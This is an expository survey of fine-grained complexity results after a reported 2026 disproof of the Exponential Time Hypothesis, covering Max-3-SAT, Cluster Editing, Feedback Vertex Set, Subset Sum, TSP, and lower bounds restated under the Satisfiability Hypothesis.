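### The Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis

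The same counting circuit also refutes the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis, proposed by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams. Max-3-SAT asks for the largest number of clauses that a single assignment can satisfy. The hypothesis is essentially that this takes close to 2^n steps even when the number of clauses is at most a constant times n.

One can refute it by giving each clause a variable that records whether the clause is true, and counting these variables with a circuit. This takes O(m) variables, which is O(n) for sparse formulas. Majdoddin points out that the refutation therefore follows from either disproof of ETH by a circuit reduction that Impagliazzo and colleagues already had, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions this. Anthropic's recursion also solves the problem directly if the tables in its network hold integers that track satisfied clauses. For every j, it then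 computes how many assignments satisfy exactly j clauses, in time 2^(O(m/√log m)). As with 3-SAT, the gain is purely theoretical. With one clause per variable, Majdoddin puts the crossover with the best Max-3-SAT algorithms at about 2^1016 clauses, down from 2^68364 before his improvements.

Algorithms for dense Max-3-SAT are no faster than before. A formula can have on the order of n^3 clauses, and a circuit that counts the satisfied ones needs about as many variables. Sparsification does not help either, because it preserves the assignments that satisfy every clause but not the number of clauses that other assignments satisfy.

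### Conditions that involve many variables at once

Dominating Set does not fit the description of SNP above. Every vertex must be marked or have a marked neighbor. A vertex can have n−1 neighbors, so this condition becomes a clause with up to n literals. Splitting n such clauses into narrow ones can add about n^2 variables.

One can avoid this because the new algorithms count satisfying assignments. For a formula with h wide clauses, Chen and colleagues add a row of bits z_0, z_1, …, z_h and require z_(j−1) = z_j whenever some literal of the jth wide clause is true. This takes two clauses of width three for each literal. They then fix z_0 = 0 and make two copies of the formula, one with z_h = 0 and the other with z_h = 1.

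If an assignment satisfies every wide clause, all the bits must be equal, so there is one valid setting of the bits when z_h = 0 and none when z_h = 1. If the assignment violates clause j, no constraint links z_(j−1) to z_j. Flipping every bit from z_j onward then turns each valid setting for one copy into a valid setting for the other, so both copies have equally many. Subtracting the two counts therefore gives the number of assignments that satisfy all the clauses. The construction needs only h−1 new variables, however wide the clauses are.

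Dominating Set has n wide clauses, so 2n−1 variables are enough, plus O(n) for the size condition. Anthropic's paper already contained a subexponential algorithm for Dominating Set. Chen and colleagues apply the construction to Exact-One Hitting Set, one of the 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. The problem gives a family of subsets of r elements and asks for a set of elements that has exactly one element in common with each subset. For the elements 1, 2, 3 and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the two copies have six and four satisfying assignments. The difference of two matches the number of solutions, which are {2} and {1, 3}.

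The family can contain far more than r subsets, but each condition is a linear equation, and at most r+1 of them imply the rest, so the formulas have at most 2r variables. This lowers the time for counting solutions from 1.1995^r to 2^(O(r log log r/√log r)). The construction does not refute CNF-SETH, because a general formula with wide clauses has no such redundancy and may have many more clauses than variables.

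### Cluster Editing

Cluster Editing is much harder to translate than the problems so far because its solution is a partition, rather than a set or a coloring with a fixed number of colors. The problem is to decide whether adding and deleting at most k edges can turn a graph into a collection of separate cliques, called clusters. A path a–b–c needs one edit, either deleting one of its edges or adding the edge ac. For more than a decade the fastest algorithm was Sebastian Böcker's, which takes 1.62^k steps plus a polynomial.

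Yixin Cao and Jianer Chen conjectured that Cluster Editing has an algorithm with running time 2^(o(k)) times a polynomial, because a similar problem, Feedback Arc Set in Tournaments, has one. Soon afterwards, Christian Komusiewicz and Johannes Uhlmann, and separately Fedor Fomin and colleagues, proved that ETH rules out such an algorithm, even for graphs in which every vertex has at most six neighbors. The disproof of ETH in October 2026 therefore reopened the conjecture.

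The conjecture did not follow immediately from a fast 3-SAT algorithm. Known preprocessing reduces the graph to O(k) vertices, but there can be almost as many clusters as vertices. Labeling each vertex with its cluster therefore takes about log k bits, so the formula has about k log k variables. In November, *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (Firbas and Sorge, 2026) removed the logarithm and proved the conjecture. According to the paper's statement on AI use, GPT 6.1 Sol developed the main ideas of the proof.

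The main step is a graph counterpart of the sparsification lemma, which applies to formulas. Consider two adjacent vertices u and v. Putting them in different clusters requires deleting the edge between them, which is one edit. Putting them in the same cluster requires one edit for every other vertex adjacent to only one of them. For instance, if x, y and z are neighbors of u but not of v, each must either lose its edge to u or gain one to v, so joining u and v takes at least three edits.

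The algorithm fixes a threshold r and branches on "separate or join" only for pairs where joining costs at least r. Each search path therefore contains at most k/r such joins, which keeps the number of paths small for the same reason as in the sparsification of 3-SAT. Firbas and Sorge prove that the search ends in at most 2^((4k log r)/r) smaller instances. This bound is 2^(k/8) for r = 256, and for any ε > 0, a large enough r brings it below 2^(εk).

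When two vertices are merged, the new vertex gets the sum of their weights. If an edge has weight 1 and a missing edge has weight −1, this sum can be zero, which would hide later disagreements between neighborhoods. Firbas and Sorge therefore keep all weights odd. Merging two vertices makes the new vertex's weights even, so the algorithm immediately decides whether to merge it with a third vertex, which makes the weights odd again, or to separate it from that vertex. A merged vertex with no positive weights left forms its own cluster.

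When the branching stops, any two vertices joined by a positive weight have the same positive neighbors with fewer than r exceptions. It follows that every connected part of the graph is of one of two kinds:

- **Nearly a clique.** Every vertex has fewer than 4r non-neighbors. Splitting off a cluster costs so many edits that one can try all affordable ways of doing it, in time 2^(O(√k log k)).
- **Sparse.** Every vertex has fewer than 4r neighbors. After removing the parts that are already cliques, all sparse parts together have at most 16rk vertices, or else the budget of k edits is too small.

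In the sparse parts, we can assume that each cluster is connected. A few clusters may be large or have high cost, and the algorithm guesses those separately. Every other cluster has at most 256r² vertices. Each vertex has fewer than 4r neighbors, so the number of connected sets up to this size that contain it is bounded by a constant depending on r. The formula has one variable for each of these sets, clauses requiring every vertex to be in exactly one chosen set, and a circuit that adds up the costs. This encoding assigns each vertex to one of a constant number of sets, whereas the naive encoding assigns it to one of up to O(k) clusters. For fixed r, the formula therefore has O(k) clauses.

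The number of clauses is k · 2^(O(r² log r)), and the factor multiplying k exceeds 2^6000 even for r = 2. To get an explicit running time, r has to grow with k, but slowly enough that the formulas do not become too large. This gives a running time of 2^(O(k · (log log log k)^1.5/√(log log k))) times a polynomial. With the hidden constant set to 1 and base-2 logarithms, the exponent does not drop below k until k is about 2^(2^982). Firbas and Sorge say that the result is not competitive with branching algorithms at practical sizes.

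Some of that loss may be avoidable. A formula whose size is polynomial in r would improve the saving from a power of log log k to a power of log k. The saving cannot exceed the best saving for 3-SAT, however, because Fomin and colleagues' reduction turns a formula with m clauses into an instance with k = O(m). Under the hypothesis, the same reduction also excluded time 2^(o(n)) for graphs with n vertices. That bound is now unsupported, but the new algorithm does not refute it, since k can be as large as n² and the algorithm then gives no improvement. It is also unclear whether the method extends to Cluster Deletion, which allows edges to be deleted but not added.

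### Solutions that must be connected

A similar logarithm appears when the solution has to be connected. If one marks edges to form a Hamiltonian cycle, a local test can check that every vertex lies on exactly two marked edges. But two separate cycles of length n/2 pass the same local tests as a single cycle through all n vertices. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* therefore notes that there is no evident way to express connectivity in SNP with linearly many variables. One could mark pairs of vertices to record the order of a visit, but this takes about n² variables.

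A more compact encoding records a parent for each vertex of the solution, so that following the parents leads to a common root. Each parent takes log₂ n bits, so the encoding uses n log₂ n variables in total. With that many variables, the exponent in the new running time is roughly n · √log n · log log n. For n = 2^100, with natural logarithms in the running time and its constant set to 1, the exponent is about 50n, and for n = 2^1000 it is about 248n. Trying all 2^n sets of vertices is far faster. The disadvantage grows with the graph, because the encoding multiplies the number of variables by log n while the algorithm divides the exponent by only about √log n.

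This encoding would help only if 3-SAT had an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n/log n. Majdoddin's lower bound of 1/log₂ K per shared bit rules this out for any algorithm that merges a grid of nodes as Anthropic's does.

This obstacle comes from the encoding, however, and can sometimes be avoided. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Counting Feedback Vertex Sets of All Sizes in Subexponential Time, Conditionally*, avoid it for Feedback Vertex Set, the problem of deleting as few vertices as possible to leave a forest. Being a forest is as global a condition as connectivity, and Robert Ganian and colleagues had left open whether the problem has a SERF to 3-SAT. Instead of reducing to 3-SAT, Wu and Wang use the theorem on merging networks from Appendix D of OpenAI's preprint. Their result is conditional on that theorem.

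The construction starts from an algebraic identity that assigns positive and negative terms to sets of edges so that all sets containing a cycle cancel out. The remaining sum counts forests without recording a parent for each vertex. Further checks ensure that the forest contains every edge between the remaining vertices, since only edges touching a deleted vertex may be dropped. The resulting network has on the order of n(1 + log(1 + m/n)) shared bits for a graph with m edges. This is O(n) for sparse graphs but about n log n for dense ones, where the saving would vanish again.

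For dense graphs, Wu and Wang therefore use another property of forests. A forest has fewer edges than vertices, so only a small share of its vertices can have more than about √log n neighbors in it. The algorithm guesses a set that includes these vertices. Any other vertex in the forest has few neighbors there, so if it has more than about (log n)² neighbors in the graph, deciding to keep it means deleting almost all of them at once. These deletions soon shrink the graph until what remains has few edges per vertex. The running time is 2^(O(n(log log n)²/√log n)), whereas the best earlier algorithm took 1.6297^n steps.

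The same technique counts Hamiltonian cycles in subexponential time on sparse graphs. It does not extend to dense graphs, where a cycle can contain vertices with very many neighbors and the network still has n log n bits. Connected Dominating Set, which asks for a dominating set whose vertices are connected to each other, may also have a subexponential algorithm, as Chen and colleagues cite a manuscript on one. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* lowers the problem's record running time from 1.8139^n to 1.6991^n without using 3-SAT.

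### Subset Sum and the Traveling Salesman problem

Large numbers are another obstacle. A formula for Subset Sum has to add up the chosen numbers, and the obvious circuit for adding n numbers of n bits each needs about n² variables. No known translation is small enough for the October algorithms to help.

Subset Sum did become faster that month, but for different reasons. In 1974 Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni split the n numbers into two halves, listed the 2^(n/2) sums of each half and searched the lists for a matching pair. Until 2026, nobody had improved the exponent n/2 for all inputs. On 4 October, before its ETH preprint, OpenAI published an algorithm that runs in time 2^(0.49n). The Computational Complexity post's figure of roughly 2^(n/2) is therefore only approximate.

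Li and Ye (2026) independently reached an exponent of (1/2 − 1/450,000)n with a randomized algorithm in *Subset Sum via Partial Match*. Horowitz and Sahni's 1974 method writes each solution as a sum of two partial solutions in exactly one way. Li and Ye allow many ways, for example by writing a 0 as either 0 + 0 or 1 + (−1). They then keep only the partial solutions whose sums leave a randomly chosen remainder modulo a large prime. This discards most candidates, but at least one way of writing the solution is likely to survive. The hard part is finding two surviving candidates that fit together, which amounts to searching a list of bit strings for a pattern with wildcards, and Li and Ye found a slightly faster way to do this. Ignoring smaller factors, OpenAI's algorithm is twice as fast as Horowitz and Sahni's for 100 numbers, while Li and Ye's is twice as fast only for 450,000 numbers.

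The Traveling Salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through n cities, combines both obstacles, because the trip must be a single cycle and the distances can be arbitrary real numbers. The best general algorithm is still the one that Richard Bellman and, separately, Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962. For every set of cities and every possible last city, it stores the shortest path that visits exactly that set and ends at that city, which takes about n² · 2^n steps. *Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems* (April 2026) calls lowering this to c^n for some c < 2 "a notorious open problem for well over half a century".

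Faster algorithms exist only for special cases. If the distances are small integers, at most W, a method listed in *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) takes about 1.66^n · W steps. Another special case is bipartite graphs, whose vertices fall into two groups with edges only between the groups. *Traveling Salesman Problem on Graphs with Proportional Independent Set* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) restricts the table of the 1962 algorithm to reach about 1.957^n on these graphs for arbitrary distances. Jesper Nederlof's earlier bound of 1.9999^n required nearly optimal matrix multiplication. None of these results uses the disproof of ETH.

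### Records that the disproof superseded

The disproof also overtook much recent work on lowering the base c in running times of the form c^n. One example is *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (Gaspers, 2026), which proves that sparse graphs have narrower path decompositions than previously known. For graphs in which every vertex has at most three neighbors, it lowers the upper bound on pathwidth to about 0.1398n from n/6, which had been the best bound for twenty years. The construction gives each vertex a random number, correlated so that neighbors tend to have similar ones, and sweeps through the vertices in increasing order. Dynamic programming over a path decomposition takes time exponential in the width, so narrower decompositions yield faster algorithms.

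Gaspers classifies seventeen of the new running times as superseded by the October results, twelve for algorithms that use exponential memory and five for those that use polynomial memory. Among these are the running times for counting the independent sets of a graph and for Max 2-SAT, the version of Max-3-SAT with two literals per clause. For counting independent sets, Gaspers lowers the bound from 1.2330^n to 1.2287^n, but a subexponential algorithm now exists. For Max 2-SAT with m clauses, the new bound is 2^(m/6.857), down from 2^(m/6.321), but the counting circuit with O(m) variables gives 2^(o(m)).

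An algorithm can become faster and still take exponential time. The chromatic number of an n-vertex graph is the smallest number of colors needed to color its vertices so that neighbors differ. A standard method computes it in polynomial memory by counting the independent sets within each of the 2^n sets of vertices. If counting within a set of s vertices takes time 1.2341^s, Gaspers's bound for polynomial memory, then by the binomial theorem the total is (1 + 1.2341)^n = 2.2341^n. With subexponential counting, the total falls to 2^(n+o(n)), which is still exponential because the method goes through all 2^n sets.

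Gaspers lists 45 further rows of bounds that, as far as he knows, the October results do not affect. One is for Max (r, 2)-CSP, a generalization of Max 2-SAT in which each variable has r possible values and each of m constraints assigns an arbitrary real score to every combination of values for two variables. Gaspers lowers its running time from r^(13m/75) to r^(7m/48). For r = 2 this equals the 2^(m/6.857) bound for Max 2-SAT, which comes from the same algorithm. The October results do not affect the general bound because no known translation into 3-SAT can add up arbitrary real scores with O(m) variables. The list also includes a bound of 1.4214^n for the Traveling Salesman problem on graphs in which every vertex has at most four neighbors.

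Other entries on that list are also out of date, including Feedback Vertex Set on graphs of maximum degree four, listed at 1.2600^n, and Hamiltonian Cycle on graphs of maximum degree three, listed at 1.1312^n. Gaspers listed these problems because they involve global conditions and had no known SERF to 3-SAT. Wu and Wang's algorithms solve both in subexponential time.

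## Planar, geometric and counting problems: bounds restated under the Satisfiability Hypothesis

The disproof of ETH replaced the lower bound for Vertex Cover with a faster algorithm, but for most planar and geometric problems it removed the reason for believing the lower bound without supplying an algorithm. The most general way to repair these bounds is to keep the reductions from 3-SAT and replace ETH with a weaker assumption. The Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which is nine years older than ETH, is weak enough that the October 2026 disproof did not refute it, and it still supports most of the old reductions.

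### The power index

In *Power Indices and Easier Hard Problems* (1990), Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt measured a problem's difficulty by the power of the input length in the exponent of the running time. A problem's power index is the infimum of all α ≥ 0 for which some algorithm solves inputs of length L in time O(2^(L^α)). A problem with a polynomial-time algorithm has power index 0, because L^c equals 2^(c log L), and log L grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of L. An algorithm with running time 2^(√L) shows that the index is at most 1/2.

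Constant factors in the exponent do not affect the index. For instance, 5√L is smaller than L^0.51 once L exceeds about 10^70. Whether L counts bits or short words such as variable names also makes no difference, since this changes L only by a logarithmic factor.

CNF-SAT is the satisfiability problem for formulas with clauses of any width. Its power index is at most 1, because an algorithm can try all assignments, and Stearns and Hunt conjectured that it is exactly 1. Their conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), is that for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves CNF-SAT on formulas of length L in time O(2^(L^(1−ε))).

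The October algorithms do not lower the index. Xiaoyu Li observed in *What Does the Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis Mean for Learning Theory?* (2026) that one can convert a formula of length L into a 3-SAT formula of size O(L) and then solve it in time 2^(O(L/√log L)). Like the bound in terms of n, this one does not reduce the exponent by a factor that is a fixed power of the input length.

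As with ETH before its disproof, the evidence for SH is that people have looked for faster algorithms and not found them. But refuting SH takes much more than refuting ETH did, since the exponent has to shrink by a fixed power of the input length.

### Measuring formulas by variables instead of length

SH is stated in terms of a formula's length, whereas ETH was stated in terms of its number of variables. Within days of the disproof, several people proposed a weaker assumption that is also stated in terms of variables: for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time O(2^(n^(1−ε))). Most of them called it Weak ETH, but Manurangsi (2026), in *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph*, called it Almost-ETH. In November, Brunner and colleagues, who publish as the MIT Hardness Group, proved that this assumption is equivalent to SH. They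 recommend the older name, partly because Daniel Lokshtanov used "Weak ETH" for something else in 2017.

To prove the equivalence, we show that a fast algorithm of either kind yields one of the other kind. Suppose first that 3-SAT has an algorithm with running time 2^(n^0.9). To solve a CNF formula of length L, we turn each clause into a circuit of two-input OR gates, with a new variable for each gate's output. For (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d), the gates are p = a ∨ b, q = p ∨ c and r = q ∨ d, and r has to be true. Three clauses describe each gate, such as (¬a ∨ p), (¬b ∨ p) and (a ∨ b ∨ ¬p) for the first. The number of gates is at most the number of literals in the formula, so the result is a 3-SAT formula with O(L) variables. The algorithm solves it in time 2^(O(L^0.9)), so SH is false.

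The other direction is harder. Suppose an algorithm solves 3-SAT formulas with m clauses in time 2^(m^0.8). A formula with n variables can have on the order of n^3 clauses, which makes this bound about 2^(n^2.4), worse than the 2^n of brute force. For ETH, sparsification solved this problem by splitting the formula into at most 2^(εn) formulas with linearly many clauses. But for any fixed ε, 2^(εn) eventually exceeds 2^(n^0.99), so going through the list would by itself cancel the saving.

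The remedy is to let ε shrink as n grows, which makes the list shorter and the formulas on it longer. Chris Calabro, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had worked out this trade-off in 2006. With ε = 1/s, a 3-SAT formula splits into about 2^(n/s) formulas, each with O(n·s³) clauses. Manurangsi's proof chooses s as a small power of n. In the example it goes like this, with polynomial factors left out:

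1. Sparsify with s = n^0.05. This gives about 2^(n^0.95) formulas, each with O(n^1.15) clauses.
2. Run the assumed algorithm on each of them. Since 1.15 · 0.8 = 0.92, one run takes 2^(O(n^0.92)) steps.
3. Multiply the number of formulas by the time for each. The total is 2^(O(n^0.95)).

The saving in the power drops from 0.2 to 0.05. In general, Manurangsi's choice keeps a quarter of the saving, which is enough because Weak ETH rules out every fixed saving, however small.

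Manurangsi posted this argument for 3-SAT on 27 October, the day after OpenAI announced its disproof. On 28 October, a UC San Diego group calling itself the ETH Group extended it to k-SAT for every fixed k ≥ 3. Michael Lampis had meanwhile pointed out on a question-and-answer site for theoretical computer science that many ETH-based bounds still hold under Weak ETH with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. Brunner and colleagues connected these results to the hypothesis from 1990 and extended the equivalence to counting.

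Clause width, which was essential for SETH, is irrelevant for SH. If k-SAT can be solved in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for one fixed k ≥ 3, then it can be solved in time of this form for every fixed k, although ε may depend on k.

SH can also be stated using other types of constraint. Thomas Schaefer proved in 1978 that every satisfiability problem built from a fixed set of constraints on true-or-false variables is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. Brunner and colleagues show that SH is equivalent to the corresponding lower bound for each of the NP-complete problems, so a fixed power saving for any of them would refute SH. In Positive 1-in-3-SAT, for example, no variable is negated and each clause must contain exactly one true variable. Three of the eight combinations of values for a clause's three variables are allowed, so five ordinary clauses, each ruling out one of the other combinations,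 can express the constraint without new variables. In the other direction, Schaefer's reduction replaces each 3-SAT clause with a fixed number of constraints.

### The transfer theorem

Let s = n + m be the size of a 3-SAT formula, and suppose a reduction turns the formula into an instance of another problem with size at most s^(b+o(1)), where b > 0 is the blowup. By Brunner and colleagues' main theorem, if SH holds and the reduction runs in polynomial time, then for every ε > 0 the other problem has no algorithm with running time 2^(O(N^(1/b−ε))) on instances of size N.

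Suppose such an algorithm exists and we run it on the output of the reduction. Substituting s^(b+o(1)) for N turns the exponent N^(1/b−ε) into s^(1−bε+o(1)), which is at most s^(1−bε/2) for large s because bε is a positive constant. The reduction adds only polynomial time, so the two steps together solve 3-SAT with a fixed power saving in n + m, which contradicts SH.

Stearns and Hunt already knew that a reduction with blowup b can lower the power index by at most a factor of b. Together with the equivalence, this rule makes restating old bounds mostly mechanical. An ETH proof has to sparsify the formula and then keep the reduction's constants from growing. Under SH, individual proofs can skip sparsification because the equivalence already handles it, and the o(1) term absorbs constants and powers of log s.

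N can be a parameter instead of the instance size, in which case the excluded running time is 2^(O(N^(1/b−ε))) times any fixed polynomial in the input length. The reduction may also take more than polynomial time, if it runs in time 2^(O(s^α)) for some constant α < 1.

The lower bound for Independent Set on graphs of small rank-width uses both extensions. Rank-width is related to treewidth but can be small even when a graph has many edges. In 2023 Benjamin Bergougnoux, Tuukka Korhonen and Jesper Nederlof found a reduction that takes 2^(O(√s)) steps and produces a graph of rank-width O(√s). The blowup is therefore 1/2, so the excluded exponent is larger than the parameter. ETH ruled out time 2^(o(k²)) for rank-width k, and SH rules out 2^(O(k^(2−ε))).

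The theorem also covers randomized algorithms that give the right answer with probability at least 2/3, if we assume SH for them too. The difficulty is in the equivalence, which uses 2^(n^0.95) runs. If each run fails with probability 1/3, some of the answers will almost certainly be wrong. Repeating each run on the order of n^0.95 times and taking the majority answer makes it likely that all the resulting answers are right, and increases the running time by only a polynomial factor.

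### Planar graphs and points in space

Deciding whether a planar graph has a Hamiltonian cycle is the standard example with b = 2. Drawing a formula in the plane can require on the order of s² crossings between the connections, and a planar reduction has to replace each crossing with a small piece of graph, so the resulting graph has O(s²) vertices. By the transfer theorem, SH rules out time 2^(O(N^(1/2−ε))) for every ε > 0. For example, an algorithm running in time 2^(N^0.49) would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(O(s^0.98)). An algorithm running in time 2^(O(√N)) exists, so the power index of the problem is exactly 1/2 if SH is true.

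The old bound was slightly stronger and excluded all running times of 2^(o(√N)). The October algorithms do not refute it. The usual ways of writing a graph problem as a formula use at least one variable per vertex, and with N variables the new exponent is close to N, far above √N. Beating the known planar algorithm this way would require a formula with about √N variables.

In the Euclidean Traveling Salesman problem, the cities are N points in d-dimensional space with straight-line distances. In the reduction that Mark de Berg and colleagues published in 2020, the blowup depends on d. One can picture the reduction as wiring up the formula inside a d-dimensional cube. A cube of side length r fits about r^(d−1) wires through a cross-section. Connecting s variables and clauses arbitrarily needs about s wires across the middle, so r must be about s^(1/(d−1)). The volume r^d, which bounds the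 number of points, is then about s^(d/(d−1)).

When b = d/(d−1), the fraction 1/b equals 1 − 1/d. This is 1/2 in the plane (the same as for Planar Hamiltonian Cycle), 2/3 in three dimensions, and 0.9 in ten. Higher dimensions leave more room for the wires, so the bound comes closer to the one for problems without geometry.

The table lists the old and new bounds. N is the number of vertices or points unless the first column gives another measure. The SH bounds hold for every ε > 0.

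| Problem | Blowup b | Excluded under ETH | Excluded under SH | Status of the ETH bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex Cover | 1 | 2^(o(N)) | 2^(O(N^(1−ε))) | False |
| Clique, on graphs with m edges | 2 | 2^(o(√m)) | 2^(O(m^(1/2−ε))) | False |
| Planar Hamiltonian Cycle | 2 | 2^(o(√N)) | 2^(O(N^(1/2−ε))) | Unsupported |
| Planar Vertex Cover with budget k | 2 | 2^(o(√k)) | 2^(O(k^(1/2−ε))) | Unsupported |
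| Euclidean Traveling Salesman in the plane | 2 | 2^(o(√N)) | 2^(O(N^(1/2−ε))) | Unsupported |
| Euclidean Traveling Salesman in d dimensions | d/(d−1) | 2^(o(N^(1−1/d))) | 2^(O(N^(1−1/d−ε))) | Unsupported |
| Terrain Guarding | 3 | 2^(o(N^(1/3))) | 2^(O(N^(1/3−ε))) | Unsupported |

The October algorithms break the bound for Clique in terms of edges, which Computational Complexity lists among the consequences of ETH, even though its exponent is only √m. A graph with m edges always has a vertex with fewer than √(2m) neighbors, because otherwise it would have more than m edges. An algorithm can search for a large clique among this vertex and its neighbors, delete the vertex, and repeat on the remaining graph. Every clique lies within the set searched just before the first of its vertices is deleted. Each search involves at most about √(2m) vertices, so the subexponential algorithm for Clique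 takes 2^(o(√m)) steps per search, and there is only one search per vertex. No similar trick is available for the planar problems, whose difficulty is spread over the whole graph rather than concentrated in small dense parts.

### Chains of reductions

Many NP-hardness proofs start from a problem already reduced from 3-SAT, and the exponents of the size blowups multiply along the chain. If the first reduction turns size s into s^2 and the second turns size t into t^1.5, the final instance has size N = s^3, and SH rules out time 2^(O(N^(1/3−ε))).

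Planar Positive 1-in-3-SAT, the version of Positive 1-in-3-SAT whose graph of variables and clauses can be drawn without crossings, has a proof of this kind. David Lichtenstein's 1982 reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a planar one of size O(s²). In 2008, Wolfgang Mulzer and Günter Rote reduced planar 3-SAT to the 1-in-3 version with only a constant factor of growth. The total blowup is 2 · 1 = 2, so SH excludes time 2^(O(n^(1/2−ε))) for formulas with n variables. The blowup of any further reduction from this problem is multiplied by 2. If that reduction squares the size again, the total blowup is 4 and the excluded exponent is only N^(1/4−ε).

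A large product can mean either that the problem is easier or only that the reductions used are inefficient. The transfer theorem does not show which, and a more direct reduction may give a better bound.

Under SH, logarithmic factors do not accumulate along a chain of reductions. For example, one reduction to Subgraph Isomorphism on forests (deciding whether one forest occurs inside another) produces instances with O(s log s) vertices. Under ETH, one had to divide the exponent by the logarithm, so the reduction ruled out only 2^(o(N/log N))-time algorithms. Under SH, the blowup counts as b = 1, and would still count as b = 1 after ten such steps.

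### Counting solutions

The October algorithms count satisfying assignments, so they also refute #ETH, the counting version of ETH. #ETH was the assumption that, for some c > 0, no algorithm can count the satisfying assignments of an n-variable 3-SAT formula in time O(2^(cn)).

The replacement is #SH, which is SH for counting the solutions of a CNF formula instead of deciding whether one exists. SH implies #SH, because the count shows whether the formula is satisfiable. The reverse may fail, since an algorithm might find one solution quickly without being able to count them all. Bounds that need only #SH are therefore somewhat safer.

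Brunner and colleagues prove that one can again measure a formula by its number of variables instead of its length, but both halves of the proof need extra care. The usual way of splitting a wide clause does not preserve the number of solutions. It replaces (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d) with (a ∨ b ∨ p) ∧ (¬p ∨ c ∨ d). When a and c are both true, p can take either value, so one solution becomes two. The circuits of OR gates avoid this because the original variables determine the output of every gate.

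Sparsification has a similar defect. In the branch where the shared literals are meant to be false, the original procedure keeps the shortened clauses but does not force those literals to be false. The same assignment can then satisfy several formulas, so adding up their counts would overcount the satisfying assignments. A 2014 version by Holger Dell and colleagues adds single-literal clauses so that every satisfying assignment belongs to exactly one formula.

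The main application is #2SAT, the problem of counting the satisfying assignments of a formula with at most two literals per clause. Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable takes polynomial time. Nobody expects a polynomial-time reduction that turns a 3-SAT formula into a single 2-SAT formula with the same number of solutions. With such a reduction, one could decide 3-SAT in polynomial time by checking whether the 2-SAT formula is satisfiable, and P would equal NP.

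Subtraction gets around this obstacle. The clause (a ∨ b ∨ c) has 8 − 1 = 7 satisfying assignments, where 8 is the count for the empty formula on the same three variables and 1 is the count for (¬a) ∧ (¬b) ∧ (¬c). Neither of these two formulas contains a clause with more than two literals. Expanding m clauses this way would create 2^m terms, but Max Bannach, Erik Demaine, Timothy Gomez and Markus Hecher found a construction in 2025, and a simpler one in 2026, that needs only two formulas. In polynomial time, it turns a 3-SAT formula F into 2-SAT formulas G₁ and G₂ of size O(n+m) such that the number of solutions of F is the number for G₁ minus the number for G₂.

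A #2SAT algorithm running in time 2^((n+m)^(1−ε)) could count the solutions of both formulas, and the subtraction would give the count for F with a fixed power saving. #SH therefore rules out such an algorithm. The bound holds even if every variable occurs in a constant number of clauses.

In 2010 Christian Hoffmann showed that under #ETH, counting the independent sets of a graph takes time 2^(Ω(n/log³n)), where Ω means "at least a constant times". Counting independent sets is a special case of #2SAT, because the clauses that describe an independent set have two literals each. Radu Curticapean's 2015 thesis improved the bound for #2SAT to 2^(Ω(n)). That stronger bound is now false, because the October algorithms count solutions for every fixed clause width, including two. Hoffmann's bound could still be true, since n/log³n is smaller than the exponent of the new algorithms. But it no longer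 has any support, and #SH does not restore it, because every bound from #SH allows savings of more than log³n.

### Logarithms in the exponent

This insensitivity to logarithms is the main drawback of replacing ETH with SH. Molter illustrates it with the exponents s^0.99, which SH excludes, and s/log s, which it leaves possible. However, s/log₂ s is the smaller of the two for every s from 3 up to about 2^996. Because SH is asymptotic, it permits some algorithms that would be faster on any formula one could write down than some of those it excludes.

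The loss is greatest for bounds that contain a logarithm. Graph Homomorphism is the problem of deciding whether the vertices of one graph can be mapped to those of another so that every edge maps to an edge. Trying all maps between graphs with n vertices takes n^n steps, which is 2^(n log n). Marek Cygan and colleagues proved that this is essentially optimal under ETH, ruling out time 2^(o(n log n)). Their proof encodes a formula of size s in graphs with only O(s/log s) vertices.

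Under SH, the same reduction excludes only 2^(O(n^(1−ε))). A 2^(O(n)) algorithm would be a major advance on 2^(n log n), and it would yield a 2^(O(s/log s)) algorithm for 3-SAT, faster than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but it would not refute SH. Lampis pointed out this limitation in the first days after the disproof. For problems of this kind, Szeider has proposed a separate assumption about k × k Clique, the problem of finding a clique with one vertex from each row of a grid.

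CNF-SETH also remains open, but it cannot replace SH. A formula with n variables can have up to 3^n different clauses if their width is unlimited, and nobody has found a sparsification lemma for such formulas. A reduction that creates a vertex for every clause could therefore produce an exponentially large graph, which would make the resulting bound useless.

### If SH fails too

After October 2026, Brunner and colleagues thought it wise to plan for the failure of SH too. If someone found a 2^(O(√L)) algorithm for CNF-SAT, one could still conjecture that the problem's power index is positive, which is what Lokshtanov meant by "Weak ETH" in 2017. Lower bounds would still follow, but with smaller exponents. For example, if the power index of CNF-SAT were exactly 1/2, the reduction to Planar Hamiltonian Cycle would rule out time 2^(O(N^(1/4−ε))) instead of 2^(O(N^(1/2−ε))), and the best known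 algorithm would no longer match the bound.

If the power index turned out to be 0, a finer measure would be the smallest constant c such that CNF-SAT can be solved in time 2^(O((log L)^c)). Such running times are called quasipolynomial. If some constant c works for CNF-SAT, then every problem in NP has a quasipolynomial algorithm, because a polynomial increase in input length multiplies log L only by a constant. An algorithm with c = 1 would run in polynomial time and prove P = NP.

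Li's proposal instead assumes more than SH, to keep some of the logarithmic factors. For each constant c > 0, Li considers the hypothesis that no randomized algorithm solves CNF-SAT in time 2^(L/(log L)^c), where L is the total number of literals in the formula. The October algorithms refute the hypothesis for every c below 1/2. They don't settle the case c = 1/2, because the constant hidden in their running time is too large, and they are too slow for larger c.

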